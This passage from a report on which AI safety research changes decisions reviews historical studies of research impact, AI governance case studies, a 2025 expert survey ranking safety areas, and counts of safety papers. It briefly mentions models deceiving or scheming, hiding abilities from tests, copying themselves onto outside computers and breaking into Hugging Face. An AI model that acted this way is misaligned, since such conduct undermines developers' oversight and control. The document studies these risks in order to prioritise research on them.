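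Cases chosen because they succeeded are very weak evidence of the average value of technical work. Suppose 1,000 technical studies cost the same, five are worth 200 units each, and the rest are worth nothing, so the average is 1 unit. If strategy papers at the same price are worth 2 units on average, a funder who picks at random should fund strategy papers, even if she can name five brilliant technical studies and no brilliant strategy paper. But if a good reviewer can pick out 100 technical studies that include four of the five successes, those 100 are worth 8 units each on average, and the funder should fund them first. The argument for detailed work therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can tell in advance which studies will matter.

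Strategy papers have the same problem, since people remember Bostrom's and forget dozens of others. And some studies that seem worthless may not be. Christiano and colleagues might not have tried their method without earlier papers on preferences, none of which would have looked important by itself.

Strategy can make the good studies easier to find, for the reason Rozendal and colleagues gave with their gene-writing example. The scaling results were useful to Cotra because her calculation already needed an estimate of how much data a larger model would require. A funder could ask strategists which missing number or method would most change their plans, then look for technical researchers who could supply it. This would work less well for inventions, because strategists can't easily ask for an option nobody has thought of yet.

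## Does research closer to application change more decisions?

Nobody has measured whether AI safety research changes more decisions when it is closer to application. In other fields, researchers have studied similar questions since the 1960s, mostly by tracing weapons, treatments and patents back to the research behind them. Their answers conflict, partly because seemingly minor choices about how to count contributions can determine which kind of research gets the credit.

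### Weapons and civilian inventions

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending had paid off. For Project Hindsight, teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They compared each with the equipment it replaced, then traced the new technology back to what they called events, in which someone had a new idea and tested it. They documented 710 events, though the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight Final Report* (1969) says a more exhaustive search might have found two or three times as many.

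In 1967 the project's leaders classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Undirected science, done without a use in mind, accounted for 0.3%, or about two events. The military had spent about $10 billion on science and technology during the period, and industry and other agencies about $6 billion, but 95% of the events had direct or indirect military support. Per dollar, military research was therefore about 11 times as likely to end up in a weapon. This comparison overstates the military's advantage, though, because civilian researchers were mostly working towards other products, which the teams didn't examine.

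The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. TRACES (1968) covered five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules so that chemists can study them). About 70% of the research events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, in which scientists sought understanding without special regard for its application.

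### Why the two studies disagreed

The most obvious difference is how far back the researchers looked. The Hindsight teams counted only work done since 1945, a span of roughly 20 years, while the TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. Their history of ferrites runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. Non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovations, so a 20-year limit would have excluded most of it.

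But the time limit can't explain the whole difference. Out of every 100 TRACES events, about 70 were non-mission research, and about 49 of those happened more than 20 years before the innovation, which leaves 21. Even if all 30 other events fell within the last 20 years, non-mission research would still make up 21 of the 51 events in that period, or 41%, compared with Hindsight's figure of 0.3% for undirected science.

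Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what counted as a contribution. The Hindsight teams looked for knowledge that the older equipment hadn't used, so they didn't count anything that both generations relied on, such as Newton's laws. They also studied improved versions of existing weapons, while the TRACES researchers chose new inventions. Hindsight classified the development of a new material as technology, but a TRACES team could call it non-mission research if the scientists had no application in view. Hindsight also gave every event equal weight, so the invention of the transistor counted no more than a small improvement to a torpedo.

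Lane (2023), in *H – Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, sides with the Department of Defense, which sponsored Hindsight, and accuses the National Science Foundation, which sponsored TRACES, of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight's results. TRACES did let each team classify its own events without detailed rules. But Hindsight's design also suited its sponsor, and each agency concluded that the kind of research it funded mattered most.

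Hindsight is also weaker evidence about decisions than about weapons. For the Minuteman II missile, about 60% of the events took place after engineers had started developing it. The government had already chosen to build the missile by then, so this research was valuable for solving problems that came up during development, but it didn't change the government's decision.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded from the project that aiming research at a specific application wasn't enough to predict whether anyone would use it. It seemed to matter more whether scientists knew which engineers needed their knowledge, and whether engineers knew who was working on their problem. Most of the research behind transistors, inertial guidance and rocket propellants was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew the designers' difficulties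 in detail. This finding is less famous than the project's two headline percentages but more useful for choosing AI safety research. It was an informed impression and not a test, because the teams examined only research that somebody had used. Many scientists whose work went unused may have had equally good contacts with engineers.

### Clinical advances

The argument soon spread to medicine. Greek and Greek (2010), in *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, recount how the Hindsight results led President Lyndon Johnson to call for putting existing knowledge to use. The medical researchers Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps replied in 1976 with a study of the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine of the previous 30 years. According to Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010),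 they and their consultants examined 4,000 articles and judged 2,500 essential. They then selected a smaller set of key articles from the 2,500 and classified 62% of it as basic research.

Their definition of "basic" was broad. Only 41% of the key articles were written without a clinical aim, so at least 21% counted as basic even though the researchers had a clinical problem in mind. Stokes would have put that work in Pasteur's quadrant.

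*Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (Times Higher Education, 2003) reported that Jonathan Grant of the research organisation RAND had re-examined the method and found it ambiguous. A reassessment that Greek and Greek cite put basic research at between 2% and 21% of the work behind clinical advances. (Greek and Greek oppose using animals in basic research, and Speaking of Research campaigns for animal research, so both had a stake in the answer.) The true share may well differ between branches of medicine, but a drop from 62% to as little as 2% suggests that the definition matters more than the branch.

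By then the original figure had become a standard argument for funding. British research councils' spending on basic research rose from 42% of civil research and development in 1991–92 to 61% in 1998–99. Advocates often cited Comroe and Dripps to support such increases, but that doesn't show the study caused them.

Individual treatments can also depend on hundreds of papers. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* describes a later analysis which found that the cancer drug ipilimumab relied mainly on 433 publications over 46 years, and the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor on 355 over 47 years. With so many contributions, there may be no good answer to which paper made the difference.

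### Following research forwards

Hindsight, TRACES, and Comroe and Dripps all started from successes and worked backwards. This method can show how much of the successful work was basic, but not whether a basic project is more likely to succeed than an applied one. Suppose 1,000 basic projects produce 20 useful results and 100 applied projects produce 10. Tracing the 30 results backwards would show that two-thirds came from basic research, even though each applied project was five times as likely to succeed.

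*Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) avoided this problem. It identified 101 articles, published in six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983, whose authors clearly claimed that their finding had promise for treatment or prevention. By October 2002, 27 of the findings had led to a published randomised trial, 19 had led to a trial with favourable results, and five had led to a licensed treatment. Doctors used only one of those five extensively. Findings were much more likely to reach a successful trial if someone from industry had worked on the original paper, which fits the Hindsight finding about contacts. However, companies may have joined the projects that already looked best.

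A 1% rate of widespread use after two decades seems low, particularly because the papers included claims that their findings were promising. But the study had no comparison group of applied papers, and one widely used drug can justify many failures.

Of the six studies, *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) comes closest to answering the question because it compares basic and applied grants. It links more than 365,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, awarded over 27 years, to later patents. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, while about 30% produced an article that a patent later cited. There was no systematic relationship between how basic or applied a grant was and how likely a patent was to cite its results.

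In *The Dual Frontier*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) measured something very similar to directness, using 4.8 million US patents and 32 million articles. A paper is one step from a patent that cites it, and two steps away if the patent instead cites a paper that cites it. Of the articles with at least one citation, 80% connected to a later patent, typically in two to four steps. Articles that patents cited directly also tended to have more influence within science.

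The 80% figure doesn't mean that four-fifths of science is useful. People cite papers for many reasons, including politeness, and a few steps through a dense citation network will reach almost anything. Many patents also never lead to a decision to make or buy a product.

None of these studies shows that AI safety research would follow the same pattern. A company can profit from a discovery, so it has a reason to search for research it can use, whereas a minister gains much less from finding a good policy paper. Uptake in AI governance may therefore depend more on somebody taking the result to the person who decides. Uptake is also harder to observe if, as Weiss thought, most policy research influences decisions by gradually changing how people think.

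### Model welfare

Research on the moral status of AI is a good test of whether work far from action can change decisions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed whether robots could be conscious or have civil rights as early as 1964. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argued that some AI systems might soon deserve moral consideration, and that companies should start assessing their models and preparing policies.

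In April 2025 Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare, the possible interests of AI models. That August it let two versions of its Claude model end persistently abusive conversations, and in November it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

Anthropic's April announcement cites the report by Long, Sebo and colleagues, which built on an earlier project that the company says it supported. Kyle Fish, one of the report's authors, had already joined Anthropic to work on model welfare. The documents therefore show a connection, but they don't show that the report changed Anthropic's mind, since the company was interested before the report existed. The decisions were also inexpensive, and Anthropic gave several reasons for keeping old weights, including their value to researchers and to users who were attached to particular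 models. It may be easier to persuade a company with moral philosophy to take a small precaution of this kind than to withdraw a profitable product.

### Pacing and embedded evaluators

Strategists have long argued about how fast AI should develop. In 2002 Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer said it would comply.

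In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development needs to be paced and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

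The documents therefore show that two companies made a promise. Earlier research had partly made the case for it. Brundage and colleagues recommended third-party audits in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, and in 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors can't audit a model rigorously if they can only send it questions and read its answers. Evaluators who work inside a company could get better access. But the documents don't show whether any of this research influenced Amodei or Altman. The promise came two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the incidents of that summer probably did more than any paper to make outside scrutiny attractive, though the research may still have affected what the companies offered.

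Letting evaluators in is also not the same as slowing down. It was the only one of the three steps that a company could take without its competitors or a government, which may explain why companies adopted it first. A strategist who counts the pledge as a success for the whole pacing argument would be overclaiming.

### The windfall clause

The two tactical cases had very different outcomes. As far as public documents show, no leading AI developer has signed a windfall clause, although signing one was cheapest while extremely large profits were still unlikely.

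OpenAI had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and gave anything above the cap to the company's non-profit parent. It introduced the cap in 2019, before O'Keefe and colleagues published their proposal, so the proposal can't have caused it. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

The case shows that a concrete proposal with an obvious recipient can go unused for years. No company faced a deadline or a legal requirement to consider the clause, and signing it would have become less attractive to shareholders as large profits became more likely. People inside the companies may have discussed it in private, and researchers may have learned something useful by writing it, but neither benefit is documented.

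### Computing-power thresholds

A computing-power threshold places extra legal duties on a developer that uses more than a certain number of operations to train a model. The number of operations is a crude guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

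*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., July 2023) discussed thresholds for training compute and gave 10²⁶ operations as an example. That October, an executive order from President Biden required developers to report to the government about models above 10²⁶. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵. Llama 3.1 falls between the two thresholds. The European rule also lets a developer argue that its model is safe enough to be exempt from the extra duties, and lets officials apply those duties to models below the threshold.

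The dates and the matching American number, both on the public record, make influence plausible but don't prove it. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations by then, so officials who wanted to cover only the next generation of models could have picked the same round number themselves. The scaling laws also contributed by making computing power a sensible thing to regulate.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He revoked the entire order, so the revocation is little evidence of whether the threshold was a good idea. SB 53, a California law passed later that year, also uses 10²⁶. Tactical research can evidently outlast the first decision it influences, but anyone who counts only first decisions would record the order as a success and miss how briefly it lasted.

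### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues, some of whom worked for the leading AI companies, argued in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* that developers should use such tests to decide how to train and release models. That September Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to test results. The evaluation team that had examined GPT-4 advised Anthropic on the policy. OpenAI published a similar framework in December.

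Frontier AI safety policies give research an unusually short route to a decision. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes how developers set thresholds in advance, name the people who will decide, and specify which documents those people need. If a test suggests that a model has crossed a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards or withhold the model. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

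OpenAI made a larger decision in September 2026. According to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The version that OpenAI released more widely refuses advanced cyber requests.

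The documentary evidence is strongest in this case because OpenAI published its categories long before it tested Astra. It is still an inference that OpenAI would have released the full capabilities without the tests, since the Hugging Face break-in alone might have led it to restrict them.

A written rule can also change when it becomes inconvenient. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rule that ties decisions to test results also depends on the quality of the tests. Mengesha points to evidence that even sophisticated evaluations miss how risks develop in the real world, and notes that companies consider each hazard separately, so a failure that begins with a cyberattack and ends in a biology laboratory might not trigger any of the rules.

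### How long the cases took

The table gives two starting dates where a reasonable person could defend either.

| Case | First publication | First decision | Lag | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral status of AI (values) | 1964, Putnam's essay; or late 2024, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* | August 2025, when Anthropic let Claude end abusive conversations | 61 years, or about 9 months | Anthropic supported early work and hired one of the authors |
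| Pacing AI development (strategy) | 2002, Bostrom's proposal; or March 2023, the open letter | September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators | 24 years, or 3½ years | A chief executive's essay, after a series of incidents |
| Windfall clause (tactics) | January 2020 | None publicly known | More than 6 years so far | None found |
| Computing-power thresholds (tactics) | July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* | October 2023, the US executive order (revoked in January 2025) | 4 months | Unclear; possibly advice to officials |
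| Dangerous-capability evaluations (technical) | May 2023, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* | September 2023, Anthropic's policy; or May 2025, its stricter protections | 4 months, or 2 years | Company staff helped write the research, and testers advised on the policy |

The lags don't follow the order of levels. With the later starting dates, the values case took nine months and the strategy case over three years, while the tactical cases include both one of the shortest lags and the only proposal that nobody adopted. With the earlier dates, values and strategy look extremely slow. The result depends largely on how far back one looks, as it did in the disagreement between Hindsight and TRACES.

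In at least two of the four cases that led to a decision, someone involved in the research had a connection to the organisation that decided. But the windfall clause also came from people with contacts in the field, so contacts weren't enough to bring about a decision.

### What a fair sample would need

Five cases can show that research at every level can precede a relevant decision, but not how often it does at each level, because four of the five are famous partly for what followed them. Anthropic and OpenAI made most of the decisions, and they may be unusually receptive to research or unusually willing to publish their reasons. Decisions of very different importance also count equally, such as letting a chatbot end a conversation and restricting the most powerful hacking tools.

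A fairer study would start with research whose outcome the investigators don't yet know, as Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did. They could list everything that several funders paid for in a given year, draw a random sample from each level, and follow every project for the same length of time. The people assigning the levels must not know the outcomes, because they might otherwise be tempted to call successful work practical. The investigators would also need to decide beforehand what counts as a decision and ask decision-makers what they would have done without the research.

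If 5% of strategy papers and 10% of tactics papers changed a decision, such a study would need about 435 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to run for many years to give values research time to affect decisions. A ten-year follow-up that ended now could include only work published by 2016, when the field was much smaller and few companies or governments were looking for advice.

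Working backwards from a random sample of decisions would show how many drew on research at all, since the sample would include decisions in which officials relied on incidents, lobbying or their own judgement. Neither approach would fully separate the effect of research from the effect of whatever made people interested in the subject. A funder could get stronger evidence by choosing at random among proposals it rates equally highly, then checking whether the topics it funded led to different decisions from the ones it turned down.

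## Which research do experts rank highest, and where does the effort go?

Nobody has studied a representative sample of research to find out which work changes decisions. A funder who has to choose this year can ask specialists what they would fund, then check whether the field is already working on it.

### The 2025 expert survey

The most detailed survey of specialists came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical AI safety research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Most of those invited had written papers in these areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area.

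Respondents chose areas they knew about and gave each one two ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For importance, they judged whether solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they judged whether another $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They scored the 76 areas that had at least three ratings of each kind.

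| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models get larger | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
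| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests for the ability to attack computer systems | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Experts ranked practical evaluation much higher than theory. Nine of the 15 areas that O'Brien and colleagues highlight as most promising are about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. The three lowest-ranked areas all concern the mathematics of why neural networks learn as well as they do.

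The respondents preferred practical work, but not specifically work close to decisions. Forecasting models' abilities from their scale, for example, is narrow technical work that mainly serves strategy. A forecast that the next generation of models will be able to write working malware helps people judge which plans they will need and how soon, but a minister couldn't decide what to do from it alone. One respondent worried that such research would also help developers build more capable models, a concern that also applies to the original scaling laws.

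### How much weight the ranking can bear

A single response could change the order at the top. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. One more respondent answering "neutral" on both importance and tractability would have lowered its score from 21.25 to 18 and moved it from first to joint ninth. The same answers would have lowered the score of the sixth-ranked area, which had 16 raters, by only about 0.7 points.

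That sixth-ranked area is the search for harmful abilities that existing tests miss, including abilities that a model deliberately hides. Its ranking is probably the survey's most reliable, because the area had the most raters and they agreed closely. Some of them still had doubts about the work, including a concern that researchers may be able to find only abilities they already suspect.

Different people also rated different areas, so some gaps between areas may only reflect how generous the raters were. The three people who rated the importance of weapons tests may have been more generous than the nine who rated agent monitoring. Many respondents probably rated their own specialism, but the survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether this raised the scores.

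Multiplying the ratings makes them look more precise than they are. A 5 means that someone strongly agrees that the risk would fall significantly, but it doesn't measure how far the risk would fall. An area that could prevent a tenth of severe harm and one that could prevent nearly all of it might both get a 5, although the second would prevent nine or ten times as much harm.

The highlighted list also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues say that all 15 areas averaged at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but two fell short on tractability. Safety in interactions between several AI systems scored 3.86, and the mechanisms and limits of reasoning in language models scored 3.5. Based on the survey's figures, the areas ranked 16th and 19th should have taken their places. The 16th covers transparency and communication between AI agents. The 19th is pluralistic value alignment,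 which means designing AI to accommodate people with different values, so the mistake kept a values-related area off the list.

### Important but hard

The tractability question favours work that can show results quickly and cheaply, which affects the ranking of computer security research most. Respondents rated controlling access to a model's weights 4.75 for importance, tied for third among all 76 areas, but only 2.75 for tractability, so it came 44th overall. They also thought it was important but hard to check hardware and software suppliers, to stop models from copying themselves onto outside computers, and to uncover information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers.

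Ranked by importance alone, three security areas that O'Brien and colleagues place 23rd, 41st and 44th would be in the top ten. A patient funder with a large budget should therefore use a different ranking from a funder who can spend only $10 million.

Suppose $10 million gives a 2% chance of making the weights of leading models secure, because it pays only for prototypes, while $200 million gives a 60% chance. An expert could rightly say that the smaller sum won't achieve much. But the larger programme is better value, because it adds an average of 3 percentage points per $10 million. If Coefficient Giving gives $1 billion in 2026, $10 million will be 1% of its spending, and the survey's question will suit it less well than it would have a few years ago. O'Brien and colleagues themselves recommend larger, coordinated security programmes lasting two to five years.

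The short deadline doesn't explain why theory did badly. One of the bottom three areas is the study of why very large networks often make fewer errors than classical theory predicts. It scored 3.33 for tractability, well above access control, but only 2 for importance. Respondents apparently doubted that finding the answer would prevent severe harm. Only three people rated this area, but about ten rated each of two more philosophical ones, decision theory and the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. These came 53rd and 59th, with middling scores for importance and tractability.

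### Governance, ethics and values

The survey can't show whether technical work deserves priority over strategy or governance, because O'Brien and colleagues left governance out. Too few people rated the 20 areas in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy for any of them to be scored. This low response is weak evidence about what experts in general think of those subjects, because of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy or governance.

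Some areas related to values did get scores. Managing conflicts between different values came tenth, with an importance of 4.5 and a tractability of 4. However, the survey describes this area partly as optimising for several objectives at once, which is closer to engineering than to moral philosophy. The area closest to deciding what to aim for was justifying the choice of values for AI systems, which came 37th, with an importance of 4 and a tractability of 3.5. Four people rated each area, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

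The question about importance counts a disaster that kills 100 people as severe harm and doesn't distinguish it from human extinction. Someone who cares mainly about extinction might rate weapons tests highly for the same reasons as everyone else, but value research on loss of control much more than these averages suggest.

An earlier survey did cover governance and strategy. In late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, the research organisation Rethink Priorities invited 229 people who knew about AI governance to answer questions, and 107 did. The results came out in 2023. Respondents described their overall plan for how humanity could manage the arrival of advanced AI, then said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals. (An intermediate goal is something like better security at AI companies, which people want because it makes a good final outcome more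 likely.)

The organisers ran the survey because they thought a lack of strategic clarity was holding the field back. Asking about goals rather than research areas brings the answers closer to the choices a strategist faces. But the respondents answered before GPT-4, the EU's AI Act and most company safety policies existed, so the survey is now better evidence of what the field was unsure about than of what it should fund. Its results also can't be combined with the 2025 results, because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

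### Priorities without a ranking

The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers more subjects than O'Brien and colleagues' survey and involved more people, with over 100 contributors from 13 countries. Besides its technical chapters, it groups research priorities by policy area. For cyberattacks, these include harder tests of what models can do, tools that help defenders fix vulnerabilities faster, and ways to detect groups of AI agents attacking together. For biological and chemical weapons, they include studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

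This arrangement is convenient for officials because a ministry responsible for cybersecurity can see which research bears on its work. It also groups research that is close to informing a decision with research that is much further away. An agency could begin to screen more DNA orders fairly soon, but durably removing knowledge from a model that anyone can download is still an unsolved technical problem.

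The Singapore priorities and the survey both emphasise tests for dangerous abilities, the monitoring of AI agents, and the risks from many agents interacting. This agreement is only moderately reassuring, because the people involved read much of the same research and some of them run such tests as part of their job.

The Singapore contributors also gave more attention to harms that are already widespread. They included child safety and mental health among their policy areas. They also made society's resilience to failures and misuse one of four main areas of technical research, partly because incidents were increasing and prevention had not been enough. The 2025 survey was unlikely to produce that result because its taxonomy concentrated on AI models and the systems immediately around them, and its respondents judged importance in terms of large disasters.

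The Singapore document has broad support, but its contributors agreed on a list without ranking it, so they never had to say what they would give up. Someone can support research on both DNA screening and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent) without knowing which should get the next grant. The survey does rank such choices, but it relies on the opinions of very few people.

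### What safety researchers publish

Published papers are the easiest kind of effort to count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning, three language processing and three AI ethics. The study used a language model to pick out possible safety and ethics papers from their titles and abstracts. A second pass kept those in which safety or ethics was at least as important as any other goal, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

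The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Over the whole period, 34.9% of safety papers were about interpretability, 19.3% about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and 18.2% about training methods for alignment. Silva and Oduro found only 11 papers on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, 14 on scheming and deception, 21 on policy and governance, and 6 on strategy and forecasting.

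Interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to about 33% in 2025, as work on attacking and constraining language models grew. Agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act, fell from 18% to less than 1% because the number of papers on other topics grew so much. There were about six agent foundations papers in 2020 and eight in 2025.

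Only 0.8% of the papers draw on deployed systems and 0.4% audit a system, while 94% use automated measurements such as benchmark scores. Anyone who wants to act on the typical paper therefore first needs to find out whether its result holds in a real product. But research can be close to practical action without studying a deployed system. For example, a company may use pre-release tests to decide whether to release a model.

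Silva and Oduro used these figures to argue that AI safety ignores harm to Black people. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none name Black communities. About 11% of the safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this contrast follows from the definitions, which usually place social bias in language models under ethics. Still, the contrast shows how much a value judgement about what counts as safety can affect a count of safety research.

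The classification seems fairly reliable for broad categories. A second language model agreed on 98% (after weighting) of the initial decisions to keep or drop a paper, but on only 85% of the later judgements about how central safety or ethics was. The choice of publications is a more serious problem. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Many evaluations appear in those places, and most strategy and governance research is published as think tank reports. The count of six papers on strategy and forecasting is therefore evidence that machine learning conferences rarely publish such work, but not that little of it exists.

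In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) partly avoided this problem by including preprints from the websites of 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. They compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers, sorted by the risks they address and the remedies they propose. The two fields overlapped most in work on learning human values and preferences, although they approached it differently.

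A language model then judged whether each paper engaged seriously with the other field or combined ideas from both. It judged that 95.4% of the papers did neither and only 59 did both. People checked some of these judgements, but they revised their own answers after reading the model's reasons, so their final agreement with it is weaker evidence of its accuracy than independent agreement would be. Even so, classification errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap may matter for conflicts between values, the problem ranked tenth in the expert survey, because that problem involves both what people should want and how to train a model to respect it. Few researchers seem to be working on the two questions together.

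### People and money

Counting people instead of papers shows a different distribution of effort. Arb Research, the group behind the *Shallow Review*, estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its output. Most of them are in the companies' post-training teams, which turn a newly trained model into a usable product. Wiblin estimates that hundreds of people work on interpretability.

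Interpretability produces nearly twice as many conference papers as alignment training, but it may well have fewer people working on it. University researchers need publications and can study the inside of a freely available model on a modest budget. Company staff who train models often have no reason to publish what they learn, and sometimes have commercial reasons not to.

The total depends a lot on who counts as a safety researcher. In a 2025 analysis, Stephen McAleese estimated that roughly 600 people work full-time on technical safety and 500 on non-technical work, including governance. The non-technical group hardly appears in Silva and Oduro's count. McAleese's figure for all technical safety work is also close to Arb Research's figure of 500 for iterative alignment alone. Arb Research says that its number is right only "in some sense", presumably because much of what post-training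 teams do is ordinary product development. If half of the people Arb Research counted were improving the product, the apparent gap between alignment training and interpretability could disappear.

Arb Research also spent only about two hours on each approach. It didn't try to cover policy, strategy, security or misuse, so its review can't show how the workforce divides between technical work and everything else.

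Figures for funding by type of work are even scarcer. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given $25 million for tests of how well AI agents do consequential real-world tasks. In early 2025 it invited proposals for $40 million in funding across 21 areas of technical safety, an average of $1.9 million per area. That is about a fifth of the sum the survey asked people to imagine. The funder's total has grown a great deal since then, but it doesn't show how much went to drafting rules or studying neurons.

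Companies probably spend far more than this on their own post-training staff. At $500,000 per person a year, which may be low for this industry, 500 staff would cost $250 million, excluding computing power.

### Does the effort match the ranking?

The survey's areas and Silva and Oduro's subjects don't match exactly, but they are close enough for a rough comparison.

| Type of work | Rank among the survey's 76 areas | Safety papers, 2020–2025 |
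|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities and deception | 2nd, 3rd and 5th, for three kinds of test | 25 |
| Control of models that may be working against their developers | 15th | 2 |
| Interpretability | 13th for checking and applying methods, 55th for foundations, 60th for features and circuits | 761 |
| Attacks on models and ways to resist them | 51st for defence against attempts to get round safeguards, 65th for general resistance to hostile inputs | 549 |
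| Agent foundations | 53rd for decision theory, 59th for agents within their environment | 37 |

The top-ranked area is missing because Silva and Oduro would have put most papers on scaling outside safety altogether.

The largest mismatch is in tests for dangerous capabilities, which experts ranked near the top but conferences rarely publish. Governments and companies do much of this work, and the results often appear in documents released with a new model. Detailed evidence about how to build a biological weapon is also too dangerous to publish. The Singapore contributors asked for harder tests, which suggests that more work is needed, but the 25 papers don't show how much.

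Companies may underinvest in these tests. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may benefit from understating what its model can do if a rule imposes extra duties on more capable models. If companies do underinvest, outside funders would do more good by paying for independent tests than for research that companies need anyway to sell a product. Some respondents who favoured dangerous-capability evaluations said the main obstacle was a lack of money for talented people.

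The comparison for interpretability is more useful because it separates parts of the same field. Respondents ranked checking and applying interpretability methods 13th, and the study of features and circuits 60th. This fits Google DeepMind's later decision to judge its methods by practical tasks. But respondents' ratings of features and circuits varied more than their ratings of almost any other area. A low average can mean that most people expect little, or that some expect a great deal and others nothing. A funder who thinks the optimists might be right could reasonably support some of this work.

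A gap between rank and effort isn't necessarily a mistake. Respondents judged what another $10 million would achieve, so an area may have ranked highly because few people were working on it. The responses are also more than 18 months old, and companies and governments have expanded their testing since. The comparison gives a university researcher who could do either kind of work a modest reason to prefer independent evaluation to another study of circuits. It doesn't justify a government cutting strategy to pay for tests, because none of the respondents compared the two.

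None of these surveys and counts sorts the field by level. O'Brien and colleagues sort by technical area, Silva and Oduro by subject and type of evidence, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh by risk and remedy, and Arb Research by research agenda. Converting their categories into levels would be hard. Interpretability has no agreed level, so the level of more than a third of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted would be in dispute, and researchers rarely state in a title or abstract who is supposed to use the result. A list of grants would be a better start, since applicants usually have to explain what their work is for. Someone could label each grant with the decision it should inform and the steps that remain, then add up the money.

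## How do short timelines and AI systems that do research change the priorities?

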